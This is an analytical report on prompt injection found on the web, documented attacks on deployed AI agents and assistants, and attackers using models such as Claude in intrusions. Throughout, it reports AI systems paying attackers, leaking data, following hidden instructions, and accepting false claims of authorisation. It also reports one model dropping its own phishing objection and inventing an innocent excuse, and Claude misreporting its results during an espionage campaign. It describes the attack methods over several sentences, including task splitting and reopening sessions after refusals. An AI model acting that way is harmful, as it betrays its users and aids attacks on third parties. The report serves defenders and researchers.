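3. Hidden text, and data meant for search engines, present a missing licence as the cause of the error and offer one for $3.
4. The agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet.
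5. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generates a fake key.

Human visitors see the same payment options, so the page can cheat people as well as agents.

Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and tested it on this site with 26 different models, in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the models (15%) paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how often it ran each model, and one that refused once might pay on another run.

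The test agent had no spending limit, but a $10 limit wouldn't have stopped a $3 payment. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler called its test results "measurable real-world impact", although they came from a sandbox. The evidence from outside the sandbox is weaker. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount requested on the site. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so the payment company probably knows more about victims than Zscaler does.

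In the other campaign, the attacker imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid instructions to rank the fake site first for searches such as "DeBank Login". When Zscaler also gave the models the official site, none accepted the fake. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

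Zscaler also found that the owner of the fake library had ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website. The lures include restaurant bookings, visa applications and stolen login sessions. One of the ten sites tries to make agents buy running shoes, and Unit 42 had described it in March as a separate case. The sites are apparently a series by a single author, who may have been testing which stories agents fall for. Zscaler calls the owner a threat actor, which seems likely, though a researcher running an unannounced experiment could leave similar traces.

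Sewani also infers organised tooling from different sites using the same template. This is weaker evidence, because people often copy phrases from each other, and Khodayari and colleagues found one template on more than a thousand hosts. A shared account or payment address is much better evidence that two sites have the same author. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

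### Respectable companies

Ordinary businesses manipulate AI assistants too. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies, including one security vendor, in fields such as finance, health and legal services. According to Microsoft, all of them were real businesses, not hackers or scammers.

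Attackers usually plant instructions in a web page button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember a particular company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button. The assistant receives the text as if the user had typed it, so training it to distrust web pages would do little to stop the attack.

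Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a code package and a website that generates the links. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting websites ranked higher in search results). The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It doesn't say how many people clicked a button or how many memories changed.

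Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud computing company, sent instructions directly to its users' agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using the company's command-line tool through an AI agent for about an hour when his requests began to fail. Some of the error responses contained long instructions in English for the agent to report the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which his cloud requests needed.

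The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain. The text appeared only if a request included the exact string that identifies the official tool. These checks suggested that the text came from the service itself, and the company confirmed this that week, in December 2026. It said that an agent's frequent calls had triggered a measure against automated abuse, which collected details of the agent's environment to separate suspicious traffic from normal use. It promised to stop sending such messages as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

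This explanation is plausible, and the text resembles the bot-detection prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found on hundreds of sites. But the request went well beyond asking an agent to identify itself, because an agent that complied would have handed over its user's details without asking him. The explanation also doesn't show why a single request could produce the text, though The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

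### What the searches miss

| Study | Where it looked | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, several snapshots | Unfamiliar wording, most social media; no totals |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus Censys and Shodan | Unfamiliar, encoded or non-English wording; pages shown only to AI agents |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Which payloads succeed; no totals |
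| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry, four phrases | Any other wording; tested none of the payloads |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns that it investigated | How common such campaigns are |
| Microsoft | Links in email traffic | Buttons that nobody emailed; effects on memory |

Microsoft's examples show how much a search for known phrases can miss. A request to summarise an article and remember its publisher contains no order to ignore anything, so it would pass a filter built around that order. The fake library's offer of a licence could pass too, since it relies mostly on a false explanation for an error. Neither trick is technically advanced. Defenders found them by looking at different data or by following up a suspicious site.

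Attackers can also hide familiar wording. The seller of military glasses included encoded and split-up versions of his instruction, but left plainer ones in the page. A phrase search would have been much more likely to miss the page if he had used only the encoded versions. A site can also show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and send everyone else a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues note that Common Crawl would not capture such an injection.

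Snapshots of the web also favour pranks and permanent notices over short-lived fraud, because a page that stays up for a year can appear in many snapshots, while a scam page that disappears after three days will probably appear in none. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their pages and found that, of those with an archived copy from a year before, 66% already contained an injection. They conclude that many injections last a long time, which is true of the ones they found but may not be true of injections in general.

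Even studies of the same thing can produce different results because their definitions differ. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%. Text hidden in the attributes of HTML tags was second, at 19.8% in the article (18.6% in its chart), followed by text that a style rule stops the browser from showing, at 16.9%. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of the 15,387 injections they studied, or 1.5%, as visible. About half of the 15,387 were in headers, which a server sends along with a page and browsers never display. They also counted text as hidden if it was outside the part of the page on screen. Unit 42 counts a line in a page's footer as visible, so the two teams could classify the same line differently.

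The published lists of sites are too selective for a good capture-recapture estimate. Unit 42 lists 16 addresses and Sewani lists ten, with one in common, which would suggest a total of 16 × 10 / 1 = 160. But Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 285 hosts in half of one snapshot. The estimate is probably too low because both companies published their most striking finds. It would also halve if the lists had one more site in common.

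None of the scans covers the text of private emails or documents, where an attacker could choose his target. They also mostly leave out social media. Google promised a separate study of it but does not appear to have published one. Keane's *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* examined 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, but its members are mainly AI agents, so we can't learn much from it about what people plant on LinkedIn or Facebook.

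### Attempts and successes

Most instructions planted on the web seem to fail. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found, gave each to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. As with the flan recipe, converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a line was hidden.

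The rate fell to 1.1% when the models received the page's full code, and to 0.2% when they received the raw server response, including headers. This overstates the models' resistance, since more than a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six cases, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

The 1.6% comes from summaries, not actions by full agents, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would delete a file or send a payment. It is also an average over whatever people had put on their sites, much of it nonsense. Zscaler's payment page was built for a purpose and fooled 4 of 26 models. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a low average doesn't show that an agent is safe from a well-made page.

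Later accounts sometimes report attempts as successes. Forcepoint has since described its ten payloads as "working attacks", although Sewani reported no test of any of them. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists financial losses from campaigns for which Zscaler reported none. Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), misreports Microsoft's 50 prompts from 31 companies as coming from "over 50 companies". Counting incidents from such databases will overstate the harm. There are confirmed victims, but the evidence for them comes from other cases.

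### Are attackers unskilled, or do skilled ones escape?

Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-stealing prompts that researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet put published research to use at scale. This result is fairly strong because a search for known wording works best on text that has already been published. Google would probably have noticed if many people had been pasting those prompts into public pages by February 2026. Unit 42's telemetry supports the same conclusion. In 85.2% of cases, the prompt's author relied on what Unit 42 calls social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator or calling the order a security update.

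This doesn't mean that attackers in general are unskilled. A capable attacker has good reasons to avoid permanent public pages, because he can't choose which agents visit them and any researcher may find them. He could instead email a company whose agent reads its mail, or put up a page for a few hours and show it only to agents. None of the scans was likely to catch either. The seller of military glasses knew several ways around a phrase filter, and we know about him partly because he made little effort to hide.

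Another possibility is that skilled attackers exist but have had little reason to plant injections. Google argues that injections used to be difficult, and that even a manipulated AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. As agents become more capable and attacks cheaper, Google expects both the number and the quality of injections to rise. The ten linked websites fit this forecast, since their author seems to have been testing ways to get agents to spend money while the sums were still tiny, but one author is weak evidence of a trend.

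The scans are good evidence that most people who plant instructions on lasting public pages are amateurs, marketers or annoyed site owners, but they reveal very little about anyone who is trying to avoid a scan. Researchers could narrow this gap by fetching the same pages both as an ordinary browser and as an AI agent, and comparing the results. Agent developers could go further by searching their logs for agents that abandoned a task just after reading a page, and investigating those cases regardless of the page's wording. This would also work for emails and private documents.

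## Which attacks on deployed AI systems are known to have caused harm?

Very few public cases show that someone manipulated an AI system and that a real victim lost something as a result. Security companies often list these cases together with researchers' demonstrations and failed attempts, so it helps to sort the evidence into four ranked levels.

| Rung | What the evidence shows | What it leaves open |
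|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory demonstration | Researchers made the attack work in a test they controlled | Whether the product's maker agrees that customers are at risk |
| 2. Flaw confirmed in a product | The maker acknowledged or fixed the weakness | Whether any attacker used it |
| 3. Attempt seen in the wild | Somebody aimed the attack at people who had not agreed to a test | Whether it worked |
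| 4. Success against a real victim | The attack worked, and somebody lost money, data or control of a system | How often this happens |

The ladder ranks cases by what we know about harm, so a flaw on the second rung may be far more dangerous than a prank on the third. The top rung requires both that somebody lost something and that manipulation of an AI system caused the loss. In the best-documented case, the loss is well established, but it is only probable that manipulation caused it.

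### Flaws that researchers found first

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers disclosed it in June 2025. According to Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained*, an attacker only had to send a Copilot user one email, and the user didn't have to click anything. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. Copilot then put private data into the address of an image, in a format that Microsoft's link filter missed. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service.

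EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The CVE number shows only that the flaw exists, and the score rates what an attacker could do with it. Vectra AI, a security company, cites the number as proof that attackers are going after AI systems in use, but it mentions no victim, so EchoLeak belongs on the second rung. Microsoft's Copilot logs are the best place to look for anyone who used the flaw before June 2025.

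The security company Radware showed that one email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak a user's inbox by adding the stolen text to a web address. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) explains that Radware's Zvika Babo got around this by supplying a ready-made address for every letter and digit, which ChatGPT then opened in the order that spelled out the data. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Babo published his findings in January.

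In Radware's earlier attack, the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, where the user's employer could not see it. If a criminal had done the same, OpenAI might have been the only defender able to notice.

### Demonstrations in the summer of 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

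This attacker must already have an extension in the victim's browser, but doesn't have to trick the model. The flaw is an ordinary programming mistake in the software around the model. It is serious because Claude can read so much.

In a paper from the same month, researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft describe agent data injection, an attack that does target the model. Most injections contain an instruction, and developers have trained models to spot text that reads like one. Agent data injection instead falsifies a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or which button has which number.

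The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes how the attack works. An agent's software uses quotation marks, brackets and line breaks to show where one piece of data ends and the next begins. A language model guesses where these boundaries are instead of applying strict rules as an ordinary program does. A product review can therefore contain characters that look to the model like the end of the review and the start of a new button. Incorrect characters, such as a curly quotation mark or a dollar sign, also worked.

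The researchers built three attacks on tools that people already use:

- A planted review made browser agents click "Buy Now" when they meant to open the rest of the review. The targets were Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- A comment with a forged author line passed as the work of a project's maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI would run the command in it once the developer approved.
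- A proposed code change included a fake record of a safety check, so the agent judged the code safe and moved to accept it.

Asking the user for approval was a weak safeguard in these tests. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element but didn't say which one, and the coding assistants gave reasons based on the false facts. Phrase searches would also miss such an attack. This is still a demonstration, but it is near the border between the first two rungs because it worked on tools already released.

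In August, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) described how the security company obtained full chat histories from xAI's chatbot Grok without any click by the user. The company sent the instructions in encrypted form, and Grok decrypted them in its sandbox, an isolated space for running code. A filter reading the incoming text would see only scrambled characters.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents that summer. This is better evidence of intent than a researcher's test, but building a tool comes before attempting an attack. Zscaler's payment pages reached the third rung because a real attacker had put them online, but nobody has confirmed a victim.

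### The unauthorised release of Cline

Cline is an open-source AI tool for programmers, with 5 million installs according to its makers. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program. This is the best-documented case near the top of the ladder, with accounts from the company, the researcher who had found the weakness and an outside investigator.

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anybody with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the temporary computer that handled it. The software copied each report's title into the agent's prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) what an attacker could do with this:

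1. The attacker posts a bug report whose title tells the agent to install a helper program.
2. The agent installs it, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code fills a cache, a temporary store that Cline's automated jobs share, until GitHub discards the genuine files. It then leaves altered files in their place.
4. At night, the job that builds new versions of Cline loads the altered files, which send the attacker the keys for publishing releases.

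When Khan tried the second step in a copy of the project, Claude followed the instructions every time. Cline had allowed the agent to read the project's code but not change it. The attack got around this limit through the shared cache, which the project's maintainers had apparently not realized the agent could reach. Limiting what a model can do is still good advice, but operators can easily misjudge where the limits are.

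| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately and gets no answer |
| 2 January | Khan's tests are visible to anyone in a public copy of the project |
| 28 January | An account named "glthub-actions" posts a bug report with a similar injection in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering |
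| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong key |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working keys, and he warns Cline |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the remaining key to publish the rogue version |

The release came eight days after Khan's disclosure, but the break-in that probably made it possible came earlier. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered the deleted bug report of 28 January from an independent archive of GitHub activity. He concluded that its author had copied the wording from Khan's tests, and Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public until recently. If Bargury is right, the attacker learned the trick from Khan's tests before Khan had published anything about them.

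Prompt injection was probably the cause, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own report, says an attacker "could" have used the injection, then describes a third party using the exposed key without explaining how that party got it. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but says the entry point is unclear. Bargury has high confidence in the injection, but he could not recover the code it was meant to fetch, and his link between the January account and the February release is circumstantial. GitHub's records of what the agent ran on 28 January could settle the question, if they still exist.

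The damage was small. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, but was otherwise identical to the previous release. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that an audit of earlier releases found no others that were unauthorised.

Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* gives roughly 4,000 downloads, but Vectra AI describes about 4,000 developers' machines with a persistent background program that exposed their passwords and keys. The number of machines is unknown because automated systems also download packages. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background program and that he considered the overall impact low.

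Bargury thinks a bug hunter did it as a demonstration. The payload was harmless, and the same account had just tested a different trick on a project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. This is plausible, but the culprit remains unidentified, and thousands of people had not agreed to take part.

The case therefore belongs on the top rung for its victims, because Cline lost control of a release and its users got software they had not asked for. The users escaped serious harm because the attacker chose not to use the same key to deliver malware.

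The attack is also a poor example of attackers knowing something defenders don't. Another security company had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration, and Khan's tool for tampering with the cache was public. One defender understood the whole attack 39 days before the operator acted.

### Cases with less evidence

Similarly, in July 2025, an update to a popular code editor's extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, contained instructions for the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that Amazon issued a fix two days later. Hostile instructions in an official update are much closer to reaching a victim than those on a web page, but the article mentions no deleted files, so the case belongs on the third rung.

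ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* reports that an attacker used a prompt in Morse code to steal $175,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI system. If confirmed, this would be a clear fourth-rung case. Cryptocurrency transfers usually leave a public record, so somebody could check the payment, though the record wouldn't show why the system made it. ThreatCluster collects news from other outlets, and its summary alone isn't enough to confirm the case.

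Another story comes from Kelly (2026), who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents. An assistant reportedly read a supplier's invoice containing a hidden instruction and sent a whole client database to an outside address. Kelly names no company, date or investigator, so nobody can check the story. It may be true, and a victim would have good reason to stay anonymous.

### Where the popular totals come from

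Because so few cases are confirmed, writers often cite aggregate statistics instead. None of the four especially common ones can be traced to a published measurement with a stated denominator: a 340% yearly rise in attacks, two thirds of successful attacks going undetected for 72 hours, $2.3 billion in losses, and 73% of deployments affected.

Kelly attributes the first two figures to a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes security standards. CIS's own summary page, *Prompt Injections* (2026), says that attackers are testing such attacks, "according to open-source reporting", and gives no rate of growth. Neither figure appears in the CIS press release or in Help Net Security's summary of the report, which mostly describes proofs of concept. CIS would be unlikely to leave its most striking findings out of its own announcement, so the figures probably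 came from elsewhere.

The same numbers also appear with other meanings. Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* and Agent Gate's *State of AI Agent Security 2026* both give 340%, as does the account that puts losses at $2.3 billion:

| Source | What rose by 340% | What 67% refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Attempted prompt injections, in a year | Successful attacks that went undetected for over 72 hours |
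| Astra Bastion | Prompt injection attacks | Companies with "Shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval |
| Agent Gate | Attempted indirect injections since 2025 | Not given |
| The $2.3 billion account | Financial losses, from 2024 to 2025 | Incidents aimed at customer-service chatbots and trading systems |

Four independent measurements of different things would be very unlikely to all come to 340%. Writers, or the language models that write for them, have most likely been copying the numbers and attaching them to new claims.

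Like Google's 32%, the first figure would mean little without a starting number, even if it were real. The 72-hour figure has a deeper problem, because the time an attack went undetected can be known only if someone eventually detects it. The figure would therefore leave out the attacks that nobody ever noticed, which matter most here.

The $2.3 billion figure is usually attributed to Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, but without a link, a method or a number of victims. The account that gives the figure also describes a hedge fund losing $47 million to fake news articles with hidden prompts. That would be one of the largest cases on record, but the account doesn't name the fund or cite a source.

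Vectra AI attributes the 73% figure to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, and describes it as the share of deployments in security audits where prompt injection appears. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) credits Cisco for the same percentage and calls the deployments "vulnerable". A vulnerable deployment has not necessarily been attacked. Because prompt injection has no complete fix, nearly every system that reads untrusted text is vulnerable to some degree, and the percentage depends on what the auditor counts as vulnerable.

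### Figures that do have a denominator

For its August 2026 ranking of risks to language-model applications, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. A collection like this can show which kinds of incident people report most, but not what share of deployments suffered an attack, since it doesn't include the deployments where nothing happened.

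Prompt injection came first in OWASP's ranking but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer clear examples reach a public database. That may be partly right, but the same gap between rank and incidents would appear if injections rarely worked, or if practitioners voted for the risk they had heard most about. Some injections could also be recorded under another category. When an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a file, the victim may see only the leak and report it as a disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked second.

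Surveys have a clear denominator, the people who answered. In a survey by the research company Gartner (2025), 32% of organisations reported an attack through the prompt of an AI application in the previous 12 months. This may be the most useful of the figures in circulation, but it counts attacks whether or not they worked, so a company could answer yes because one customer tried to confuse its chatbot. It also leaves out attacks that companies didn't notice, including serious thefts.

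Kelly also cites a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, in which 34.7% said their organisations had bought or built special defences against prompt injection. That can't be a share of exactly 100 people, though 35 out of 101 would round to it. The figure covers only special defences, and a company without them may still have limited what its agents can do.

SonnyLabs' *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) describes a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection flaws on the bounty platform HackerOne as a surge in attacks. These reports come from people who look for weaknesses with permission, so the number can rise because more companies offer rewards for such flaws, even if criminals do nothing new.

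Security vendors such as Check Point also publish counts of what their products have detected. To interpret these counts, readers need to know how many prompts the product inspected and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter checks a million prompts, of which 100 are real injections. It catches 90 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless prompts, or about 1,000. The vendor then reports about 1,090 detections, of which about 8% are real. If customers use AI twice as much the next year but the number of injections stays the same, the vendor will report about 2,090 detections, an increase of more than 90%.

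### Why the list of victims is short

The confirmed cases show that manipulating an AI system can plausibly lead to a real compromise, and that makers of widely used products have shipped serious flaws. These cases can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because the list could be short for several reasons.

One explanation is that attacks seldom succeed. Models followed only 1.6% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested. A thief who can get a person's password with an ordinary phishing email may also not bother to attack the person's AI assistant. Researchers can still demonstrate successful attacks because they can choose the target, refine the attack for weeks and publish after a single success, whereas a criminal has to make money from attacks on systems he can't inspect.

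Another is that victims don't notice. Kelly's statistics are unreliable, but he is right that a manipulated agent uses its own valid permissions, so the logs of a theft can look like normal work. The Cline case was also unusually easy to discover. The project's bug reports were public, an outside archive had kept a copy of the deleted one, Khan was regularly checking the nightly jobs, and the attacker revealed the result by publishing a new version. If the same thing had happened inside a private company and the attacker had quietly kept the key, there would probably be no public trace.

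Victims may also notice an attack and not report it, because they have no duty to report many kinds of loss. When they do have a duty, cases can become public. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first breach of personal data by an AI agent, according to *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026). The attacker in that case used the AI as a tool, but a regulator could learn in the same way about a manipulated assistant that leaked similar data. A regulator probably wouldn't learn about a manipulated agent that overpaid a supplier.

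Private records would look different under each of these explanations. If attacks seldom succeed, a developer that searches its old logs for signs that someone exploited a newly disclosed flaw, such as EchoLeak, should nearly always find none. If victims don't notice attacks, the same search should turn up thefts that nobody reported. If victims keep quiet, insurers and the firms that companies hire after a break-in should know of many cases that the public does not.

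## How do criminals and state groups get models to help them?

An attacker who uses a model as a tool has to tell it in words what he wants, and those words stay in the developer's logs, on the attacker's computer or on a server he has hijacked. In 2025 and 2026, developers and security companies published findings from several sets of these private records. Most of the attackers in them wanted a model's help breaking into ordinary computers, so their main obstacle was the model's training to refuse such requests.

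### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. It attributed the operation to the Chinese state and named the group GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

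The group had built its own program around Claude, which worked roughly like this:

1. A member of the group entered a target.
2. The program broke the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. It gave these to separate Claude agents, which reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.
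3. The prompts presented each task as routine technical work. The group also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing a client's defences.
4. Claude did the tasks and wrote up the results, and the program used them to choose the next tasks.
5. A person approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take.

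The false identity gave an innocent reason for requests that looked hostile, and splitting up the work kept most requests from looking hostile. Administrators check passwords every day, so an agent that receives only that task has little reason to suspect an attack. A developer can counter this by reviewing everything an account does over hours or days. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say how long the group had been active by then.

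The victims could have seen only part of this. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that professional testers also use, so a victim's logs would have shown familiar scans followed by logins with valid passwords, but not what the group had told Claude or that a model was choosing the next step. Anthropic could see both, and it also saw several operations per second at the peak, too fast for a person to direct each one. Far more data was going into Claude than text was coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files.

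The logs also showed that Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The most quoted figure from the case is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and gives no formula. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so the person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. People's share of the decisions that mattered would be much larger, since they chose the targets and approved each escalation.

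Anthropic couldn't see how attackers use other companies' models, so its suggestion that the case reflects their use too is a reasonable guess. It also published no prompts and no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks, so outsiders have to trust the company about who the group was and how many intrusions succeeded.

GTG-1002 was soon one of many groups. A public index of threat reports attaches 37 group labels to the misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. In another analysis, Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and every one fitted an existing category. But the riskiest attackers stood out by letting an agent run the whole operation and decide what to do next, and the catalogue had no entry for that. An incident can thus be new even when each technique in it is familiar, and a defender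 who waits for an uncatalogued technique would miss it.

### Records that security companies found

Straiker, a security start-up, reported in October 2026 on a group it calls CyberCartel. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) describes a system that combined Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi to attack more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, a Grok agent gathered information about the targets, four Claude agents worked out how to attack them, and another Claude model directed the operation.

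The 400 are targets, and Business Today warns against reading the number as 400 breaches. The best evidence of harm is a database that Straiker found on 24 September, which held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. Straiker named no banks, so outsiders can't ask one whether the data is genuine. Some of the data may also predate the group's use of agents, because the group seems to have been active since at least 2012 and to have added agents only in recent months.

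The story is still plausible. Anthropic investigated and revoked a compromised credential that gave the group access to Claude. Trend Micro, another security company, had also found two agent-assisted campaigns in Latin America, one against government bodies and one against financial organisations in Brazil. It confirmed that some of this activity led to data theft. None of this shows how many of Straiker's 400 targets lost anything.

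Gambit Security has documented ransomware crews, who lock or steal a company's files and demand payment. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes Gambit's study of three unrelated attackers, one of whom used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, he was an affiliate of a ransomware service called The Gentlemen. When Claude refused a task, he opened a new session and claimed to be authorised, and Claude then carried out parts of the attack by itself. Opening a new session helps because the model's input no longer contains the refusal.

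Gambit later published six weeks of session logs from another ransomware operation, Aurora. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* reports that the attacker used Cursor, a coding agent, against ten organisations between 8 April and 21 May 2026. Reuters reported at least seven confirmed breaches. This is stronger evidence of harm than Straiker's, and it also comes from systems the attacker left exposed.

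| Case | Whose record | What the attackers claimed | What they did after a refusal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The developer's logs | To be security staff testing defences | Not described | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| CyberCartel | A security company's investigation | To be an authorised red team, or running academic or internal tests | Switched from Claude to Kimi, then to ready-made attack code | A database of stolen records; number of victims unknown |
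| The Gentlemen's affiliate | A security company's investigation | To be authorised | Opened a new session | Intrusions into six organisations |

### False claims of permission

All three sets of attackers said they had permission. In August 2026, Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, described a wider collection of prompt logs and settings that attackers had accidentally exposed from agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of these attackers also claimed permission, saying that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, and the models often accepted this without proof. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

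Some attackers wrote the claim into the agent's memory, so that every later session assumed from the start that all targets were approved. Others split the work, as GTG-1002 had done. The makers of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents and described hostile actions in neutral words. Talos found hardly any sign of a model objecting.

A model could also abandon a correct judgement and supply its own reasons for doing so. One man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model responded that his plan was close to phishing. He then claimed that the recipients were former users of his website. The names of his datasets suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for the names.

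Refusals sometimes held. In one operation, the model refused to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation, and declined to make a form for stealing passwords. But it helped attack other systems after the user briefly claimed to own them. In another case, a model kept objecting to a man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs and wanted to use them to flood websites with traffic, but it had already built the basic tool for him.

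Talos could study only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed, and it doesn't say how many requests the models refused. Skilled attackers may use better methods and remove the evidence. Still, these logs are more informative than the phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' study because they show the simple method working.

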